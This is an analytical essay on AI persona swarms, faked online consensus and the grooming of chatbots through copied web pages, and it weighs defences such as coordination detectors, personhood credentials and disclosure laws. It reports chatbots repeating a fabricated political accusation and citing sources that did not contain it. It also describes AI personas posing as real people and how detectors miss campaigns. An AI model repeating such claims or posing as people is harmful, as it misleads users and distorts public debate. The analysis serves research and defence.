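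More than 850,000 people viewed the video in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that has used fake whistleblowers before. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it.

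Developers don't retrain major chatbots overnight, so the claim almost certainly reached them through live web search. The Council says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots at all. A new accusation creates a data void by itself, because hardly anyone has time to check it in the first few hours.

A single account posted a video, and widely used AI tools repeated the video's claim with what the Council calls "the authority of an answer rather than a post". However, NewsGuard's staff obtained the documented answers by questioning the tools, and it is unknown how many voters received such answers.

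### Do copied pages work like a fake crowd?

Hundreds of sites carrying the same story seem to be a version of the forty tap water complaints, intended to mislead AI systems instead of people. A chatbot that found a claim on ten sites and treated them as ten independent sources would make the same mistake as the neighbour. Lawfare describes a similar process, in which a story saturates fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

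The evidence fits another of Asch's results better. Adding people to his majority made little difference once it had three members, but giving a participant a single ally cut errors by three-quarters. Alyukov and colleagues' chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly on topics that hardly any reliable page covered. This suggests that a lack of contradiction matters more than the number of copies. One page on a neglected topic might then help an operator as much as a hundred would, and one accurate article could do a lot to correct it.

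That is only a guess, because the test didn't vary the number of pages. Usman and Williamson did vary the number of campaign accounts that their simulated AI readers saw, and found that four accounts had no reliable advantage over one when exposure was equal. Repetition may matter more in training, since models more readily learn what appears often in their data, but developers routinely remove duplicate text.

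Even if copied pages sway a chatbot the way a majority sways a person, the user never sees that majority. She gets one answer from a tool she may trust. LLM grooming could therefore depend on faked agreement to influence the chatbot, and on trust in a single source to influence the user.

### Doubting real people

In the town forum calculation, the mere possibility of a swarm can make genuine posts almost useless as evidence, but there is only limited research on whether people really become that suspicious.

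The Reddit experiment gave one community a reason to be suspicious. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Trust came up repeatedly in the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement. But people who comment on a scandal are usually the ones it upset, so their comments can't show whether trust fell across the forum or whether any drop lasted.

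Alyukov and colleagues cite findings that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people more sceptical of credible content and increase support for repressive policies. These findings concern disinformation in general rather than fake crowds, so they are indirect evidence that warnings about swarms, including the one in *Science*, could add to the distrust they describe. Alyukov and colleagues also point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. An operator with no swarm could still benefit if people believed it had one.

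Warnings can also protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 1,992 and 1,216 Americans, in which warning people before they talked to a persuasive AI reduced its effect by about 46%. That is useful if the AI is misleading them, but people who discount whatever an AI tells them will also discount what is true. The harm could be greater on a forum, because readers who can't tell AI personas from people may discount what everyone says.

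### The case that the fears are overblown

If alarm itself does harm, it matters whether the alarm is justified. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown.

Simon and his colleagues accepted that AI would make misinformation cheaper to produce, but they didn't think a lack of supply limited its reach. The internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, and most of the reading was done by a small minority who were inclined to believe it. They doubted that better-made fakes would change much, since propagandists could already produce convincing ones and often didn't need to. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive than ordinary ones, and noted that these would still have to reach people.

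Later evidence has supported them on personalisation, which added less than half a point in the British experiments. The Zurich team's personalised replies also did hardly any better than its generic ones. Their point about attention holds up well too. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues write that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more than quality.

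Simon and his colleagues' doubts about quality look weaker now. An AI that can out-argue world champions has an ability that few propagandists could previously buy, although much of its advantage comes from conversation rather than from better fake articles or images. The Talarico case also complicates the idea that misinformation mainly reaches people who want it, because a voter who asks a chatbot whether an accusation is true may be trying to avoid being misled.

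Their argument was about false content, so it doesn't directly address the claim that fake people can mislead with true statements. But the point about attention also applies to fake crowds, because people can't be persuaded by a fake majority they never see.

### Harassment and the other harms

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass journalists, politicians and academics with abuse that looks spontaneous, driving some of them out of public life. This depends partly on faked agreement, since a target may mistake a thousand hostile personas for the public, but a thousand threats are frightening even to someone who knows the personas are fake. Swarms could also keep social groups apart by telling each a different false story, which requires faked agreement only within each group. Efforts to keep voters at home or discredit election officials could use a fake crowd, a convincing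 lie or both. Attention would drift towards celebrities because people would distrust ordinary accounts. These are all projections, and the article includes no measurements of AI swarms causing any of them.

### A finding or a priority?

The table compares the harms by what they require and how good the evidence is.

| Harm | Does it need faked agreement? | Does it need a swarm? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
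| Synthetic consensus | Yes | No, but a swarm could make it more convincing | Many experiments on majorities, few on hidden AI personas |
| Persuasion by one AI | No | No, but a swarm could reach more people | Very large experiments, mostly with paid volunteers |
| False claims in AI answers | No, though copied pages may imitate it | No | Small audits and individual cases |
| General distrust | No, only the belief that it is common | No | Indirect |
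| Harassment | Partly | No, but a swarm could make it cheaper | A projection |

The Max Planck Society calls synthetic consensus the main danger. To establish this as a finding, someone would have to estimate how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do. Neither the *Science* article nor the essay by Marcus and colleagues includes such estimates, although the essay's argument about democracy discusses the independence of voices before LLM grooming.

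The experiments can't establish a ranking either. When Alister and colleagues showed people four users who agreed, beliefs typically moved about 23 points further than when the four were split. On Alister's private social network, a campaign by six hidden accounts moved people by 1.3 points at most. The average chatbot conversation in the British study moved people 9.4 points, so faked agreement had a much larger effect than the chatbot in one experiment and a much smaller effect in the other. People judged isolated claims in the first experiment, while in the second the campaign placed a few posts among thousands on subjects such as climate change.

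The emphasis on synthetic consensus is therefore a judgement about priorities, and there is a reasonable case for it. Fact-checkers already look for false claims, but they have no way to object to a true statement from an invented person. Faked agreement can also contribute to several of the other harms, including harassment and distrust. However, ranking the dangers by the strength of the evidence would put the persuasive power of a single AI first.

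The choice has practical consequences. Even if every account on X had belonged to a verified human being, one of those people could still have posted the Talarico video and Gemini could have repeated it.

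## What defences follow if faked agreement is the problem?

The fake video about James Talarico contained a specific lie that fact-checkers could refute. The 50 personas in the town's forum could argue for plan A without making a false claim about it. But a moderator who knew that one operator ran all 50 accounts could remove them without taking a side on the pipes.

This is why Schroeder and colleagues aim their defences at secret coordination. They call fact-checkers "remarkably accurate", but they don't want any central body to decide what is true for everybody. Somebody still has to decide how much coordination is suspicious, which is difficult because real neighbours who campaign together for plan A are coordinating too.

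### Five proposals and a market

Marcus and colleagues make five proposals.

1. Platforms would watch continuously for accounts that behave too similarly for coincidence, instead of waiting until a campaign has gone viral and then purging its accounts.
2. Researchers would build artificial social networks, release test swarms into them and see which defences fail.
3. Anyone who wanted to reach a large audience would need a credential showing that they are a unique human being, but not which one.
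4. Laws would guarantee approved researchers free access to platform data.
5. An AI Influence Observatory, made up of independent academic groups and charities, would publish verified reports of swarms posing as the public, without judging whether their posts were true.

The *Science* article proposes a version of each, though it would have policymakers encourage data access rather than guarantee it. It also proposes measures against the market for fake engagement, which sells everything from extra followers to whole influence campaigns. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, ignore fake likes when they rank posts or share revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in money. They suggest that advertising markets and app stores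 could drop platforms that refuse.

Cutting off revenue would hurt people who run fake accounts for profit, but it would matter less to a government that doesn't expect to profit from its propaganda. Making working accounts scarcer would affect both. Only about a tenth of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its AI agents worked, so each working account cost it about ten times the purchase price.

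Researchers have tested detection on many real campaigns and have started testing it in simulations. There is much less evidence for the other proposals. Even the detection studies measure whether software finds the right accounts, not whether removing them gives readers a better idea of what the public thinks.

### How software finds coordinated accounts

Diogo Pacheco and his colleagues at Indiana University developed one of the standard approaches to detecting coordinated accounts in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). One of them, Filippo Menczer, later coauthored the *Science* article, which cites this work. They start with a guess about what independent people would be unlikely to do, such as repeatedly posting the same unusual pictures. Their software records which accounts posted which pictures and links pairs of accounts that have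 many in common. It can give less weight to popular items, since thousands of people might mention the same celebrity without coordinating. Finally, it discards the weaker links and looks for groups among the accounts that remain.

When Pacheco and colleagues applied this to tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, they found three groups containing 315 accounts. One group supported the protests and two opposed them. Some of their pictures were the same image with different cropping or brightness.

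Software that looks for bots one account at a time would have missed many of the accounts this approach found. In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check, a bot detector rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like. This is encouraging for anyone worried about swarms, because a convincing persona might still be detectable through its connections to other accounts.

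Much of the coordination on X is still easy to recognise. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports copied text and concentrated retweeting, both old techniques. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) uses a dataset of 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that wrote 495 million posts in about two years. These studies show that existing methods can still find plenty of coordination, but they do not measure how much those methods miss.

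### What counts as a coincidence?

Two residents who check the town's forum over breakfast will often post within minutes of each other. Software will flag this as suspicious if it treats people as equally likely to post at any hour, but not if it accounts for each resident's routine. A news story about a burst pipe could also make dozens of residents post at once.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä tested how much such assumptions matter. They compared accounts from 26 known influence operations with ordinary accounts, looking at seven kinds of behaviour, such as sharing links or replying to the same post. For each pair of accounts, they used four definitions of chance to calculate how often chance alone would bring the two accounts' actions as close together in time as they were.

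The researchers also calculated when a coordinated group should be easy to detect, based on its size, the number of other accounts, and how strongly its members' behaviour stands out. Under the definition that attributed the least to chance, 84% of the combinations of operation and behaviour should have been easy to detect, compared with only 36% under the definition that allowed for how each link or post became popular. Allowing for more innocent explanations made ordinary accounts look less suspicious, but it also made some of the real coordination look innocent.

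Under every definition of chance, the software found an unusually close-knit group in almost every dataset, whether or not that group was the influence operation. When the researchers combined all seven kinds of behaviour, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts their main method picked out belonged to the operation, depending on the definition. So a tight cluster isn't evidence that anyone is running an influence campaign. Iannucci and colleagues cite earlier research in which apparent coordination between different states' operations lost its statistical support once the analysis included ordinary users.

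Combining several kinds of evidence should make coordination easier to detect. In theory, seven independent and equally strong signals would let software detect coordination weaker by a factor of √7 (about 2.6) than a single signal would reveal. The real improvement was smaller because members of an operation did different things. The method still matched the known operations better than earlier methods, especially when it examined one well-chosen behaviour at a time.

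However, somebody had already caught all 26 operations, so a method could do well on them and still miss better-hidden ones.

### When most alarms are false

Even a detector that seems very accurate can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It would flag 95,000 fake accounts and 999,000 real ones.

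| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Real | 99,900,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,094,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged accounts are fake. For at least half to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 real accounts.

The platform could give the flagged accounts a second test. If this test were as accurate as the detector and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90% of the accounts that failed both would be fake. But if both tests relied on posting times, a night-shift nurse who failed one would probably fail the other.

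The same detector would do much better on a forum that a swarm had already entered. Among 80 real members and 27 personas, it would flag about 26 personas and one real person, so 97% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Continuous monitoring is therefore more defensible as a way to choose which conversations to investigate than which accounts to delete.

Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, while leaving room to correct mistakes. In the example, such disclosure could cast public suspicion on nearly a million real people. A platform could avoid much of this harm by disclosing only the cases it had confirmed.

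### The cost to real movements

One of the largest groups that Pacheco and colleagues found consisted of people using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump from its users' accounts whenever someone died from gun violence. On a single day in October 2018, their software grouped together 404 of these accounts, which were part of a larger network of 1,175. The accounts were coordinated, but the people behind them weren't necessarily fake. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether coordination is authentic or malicious, and recommend that people inspect the results.

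False alarms can also affect some political groups more than others. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected more than a million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging platform Telegram, most of them about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran or related geopolitics. They then added fictional AI-written campaigns to the data, so they knew which channels a detector should find.

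Detectors that looked for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posts each worked on only some of the campaigns. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better overall. But to find 80% of the channels in one of the hardest campaigns, it also had to flag about 17% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of Iran-aligned channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones.

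In another test, a detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. These percentages are rough because the Israeli sample was so small, but they show that switching detectors can change which side is most affected by errors. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state media resemble one another, and detectors can wrongly flag the resemblance as a campaign.

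Whoever sets the threshold decides how many real people may come under suspicion for each fake account caught. A platform that earns money from activity may set it too high. A government may want to set it low for its opponents and high for its supporters. Schroeder and colleagues recognise both dangers and warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms.

The African cases in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggest that governments might retaliate against enforcement they dislike or turn it to their own use. Uganda blocked social media during its 2021 election in response to the removal of accounts linked to the government. Ethiopia's government has used the language of fact-checking in its own propaganda.

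Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone using these detectors check their errors separately for each community. The penalty could also depend on the strength of the evidence. Asking an account's owner for further proof is less harmful than deleting the account, but it is still a burden if most of the owners asked are real people.

### Can a simulation show which defences work?

Marcus and colleagues propose simulation, which they compare to a fire drill. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried something close to this. They simulated part of Telegram with 100 AI agents, each imitating a real channel, and released some of their fictional campaigns into the simulation.

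Every detector failed, including the one that had identified similar campaigns almost perfectly in the real data. This was partly because the simulated channels used the same language model and reacted to the same news, so every channel looked coordinated and the campaigns were hard to pick out. By that detector's measure, a typical simulated channel was about 40 times more similar to other channels than a real one was.

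An engineer who relied on this simulation might have discarded a useful detector. The researchers learned more by inserting artificial campaigns into data from real users. A simulation could still help find faults if its designers first checked that its ordinary users were as varied as real people.

In the simulation, some ordinary agents that saw the campaigns' posts also began repeating the claims in their own words, and the detectors flagged several of them as campaign members. Detectors on real platforms could make the same mistake about a neighbour who believed the tap water complaints and started posting his own.

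### Proving you are a person without saying who

Detection is meant to find fake people after they have joined a platform, whereas proof of personhood is meant to stop them from joining in large numbers. In August 2024, 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations set out in *Personhood credentials* how it could work while keeping people anonymous (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). In their proposed system, an issuer must give each person no more than one credential, and the credential must not let anyone trace that person's activity from one website to another.

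A resident of the town might go to a government office, show that she is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, and store the credential on her phone. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum also receives a pseudonym that works only there. If she tries to register again, the forum can detect that the credential is already in use. If she joins a dating site, she gets a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't link them even if they cooperate with each other and the issuing office.

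Adler and colleagues based this on what they thought AI couldn't do, which was turn up in person or break advanced cryptography. The cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve efficiently in 2024, so designers would need to keep checking it as AI improves.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, so if a forum accepted credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts. Adler and colleagues still favour several issuers, because people could choose one they trusted and no single organisation would control who counts as a person online.

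About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential system based on government papers would exclude many of them. Refugees might find it especially hard to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could refuse to give one to a dissident. Even a dissident who had one might stop posting if he didn't believe the promise of anonymity, and the credential wouldn't protect him from other kinds of online tracking. In Egypt, opponents of the government have used accounts without personal information to reduce the risk of retaliation.

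Making credentials optional would reduce these harms, but readers might ignore people without one or take them for bots. That would work against the aim of making public opinion easier to hear. Requiring a credential only from people who reach large audiences, as Marcus and colleagues suggest, would spare most users. But it would not cover places like the town's forum unless the moderators there chose to require one.

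### Renting a person

A credential shows that a real person obtained it, but not that the same person is writing the posts. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that credential systems' guarantees hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Adler and colleagues also accept that a website may struggle to tell when a verified user has handed an account to an AI agent.

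Kunst and colleagues describe RentAHuman.ai, where people already take on tasks that AI directs and pays for. A swarm operator could pay people for the use of their credentials in much the same way. Schroeder and colleagues suggest checking periodically that the right person still controls an account. This would help against hijacking but less against rental, because the owner would willingly complete the check.

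If people charged $10 a month to rent out a credential, ten thousand accounts would still cost an operator $100,000 a month, which would put off many companies but few governments. The 50 accounts that reversed the apparent majority in the town's forum would cost $500 a month. Proof of personhood would therefore protect small communities less than national platforms, even though small communities may be where online opinion is most worth protecting.

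The credential wouldn't show that its owner lived in the town, either. To count residents, a forum would also need proof of residence. But the more a credential reveals about its holder, the easier it is to identify that person in a small town.

### When every account passes

Cyborg propaganda would pass any test of whether an account belongs to a human, because real supporters post the AI-written messages. All 5,000 supporters in the tax bill example could hold a valid credential, use only one account and agree with what they post. Checking these things would not reveal the organiser who gave them the message.

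Kunst and colleagues therefore want to regulate the organisation behind the app instead of the people who use it. Under their proposal, a company would have to register and disclose its funding, as an American political action committee does, if its software wrote or selected the posts, a central instruction determined their content and timing, and a political client paid for the service. The people who posted would keep their right to speak, and anyone could find out who was paying.

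These companies sell their services openly and rely on app stores, so they should be easier for regulators to find than a hidden botnet. But the three conditions leave a large gap. A billionaire who built an app for his own campaign, or a party that wrote its own software, might have no paying client and so avoid registration. The rule would also be hard to enforce against a company whose client was its own country's government.

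### Telling readers how many people are speaking

Platforms could also tell readers when several voices may have one source. Schroeder and colleagues propose an optional "AI shield" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm, briefly explain where they seem to have come from, and let users hide them. Users could share anonymous feedback to warn others, but swarms could abuse this by falsely reporting their opponents.

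Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether such labels would work. Readers of the articles on Japan's economy could see that the articles relied on the same expert, but barely discounted them for it. Connor Desai and colleagues had more success when they explained how the original sources had used evidence. People also often resisted Lee and Lee's AI agents when the agents seemed scripted.

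None of these experiments tested a label such as "these 40 accounts probably have the same operator". Such a label is a clearer warning than a repeated citation, which can have an innocent explanation. A useful test would show people the tap water complaints with and without the label, then ask how many residents they think have noticed a smell. It should also include some wrongly labelled posts by real residents, to measure how much genuine testimony people disregard.

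Labelling AI personas could mislead readers even when every label is correct. If a platform catches only half the personas in a swarm, readers may assume the unlabelled ones are real. A platform could avoid this by leaving suspicious accounts out of its vote counts and rankings without telling readers that the rest are genuine.

Schroeder and colleagues also consider using openly labelled AI agents to warn communities and post accurate information. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of their countermeasures, because a government could use such agents against its critics. The agents are also poorly suited to countering faked agreement, since accurate information about the pipes would help residents choose a plan but wouldn't show them how many of their neighbours wanted it.

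### What governments and platforms have done

The European Union already has laws that touch on several of the proposals, though it didn't write them with swarms in mind. Kunst and colleagues describe three of these laws in their 2026 legal review.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives researchers a right to request both public and non-public data. The right to public data dates from 2023. The EU adopted detailed rules for non-public data in July 2025 and opened a portal for requests in October. Kunst and colleagues cite evaluations showing that platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data. The rules also don't explicitly cover the data researchers would need to detect coordination, such as posting times, connections between accounts and groups of similar posts. Researchers must justify the data they ask for, which is difficult if they don't know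 what a platform holds.

The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. It also requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to write text that informs the public about important matters, but not if a person has reviewed the text. A campaign app's operator may be able to avoid disclosure by having an editor glance at the drafts. The law applies to individual pieces of text, so readers wouldn't learn from it that 5,000 of them had the same origin.

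EU rules on political advertising, most of which have applied since October 2025, cover some coordinated political messages but include no full test for whether a campaign is coordinating supposedly independent speakers.

In the United States, no federal law gives researchers a comparable right to platform data. A law called Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the constitutional right to free speech limits how far the government can regulate those posts. Kunst and colleagues think disclosure rules are more promising, especially state rules, because the Federal Election Commission is deadlocked.

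Platforms already have their own rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which Facebook, now Meta, defined in 2018 as groups working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Kunst and colleagues cite research showing that the company later narrowed its focus to hostile "threat actors". A domestic campaign that openly recruits real supporters could therefore fall outside the rule, even if readers don't know that its posts are coordinated.

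Proof of personhood has spread fastest in businesses where a fake person can cause an obvious loss. World, the best-known provider, uses biometric checks to issue one World ID to each person. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that the foundation behind it planned to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that in October World launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents. These uses will test whether large numbers of people are willing to carry such a credential, but not whether it stops anyone from faking public opinion, because people don't look to services like banking to learn what the public thinks.

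Parts of an observatory already exist. Indiana University has an Observatory on Social Media, where Pacheco and colleagues developed their detection method, and journalists, companies and research centres have exposed several of the campaigns of 2024 to 2026. Schroeder and colleagues propose a network whose members would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports together. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still described a similar international early-warning network as something that could be built.

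The two original texts also disagree about the role of governments in the observatory. Marcus and colleagues insist that it must not be government-run, while the *Science* article ends with a scenario in which governments launch it. Governments could pay for it without running it, but they are also among the most likely operators of swarms. An observatory that depended on one government for money would be in a weak position to report that the government's supporters were fake.
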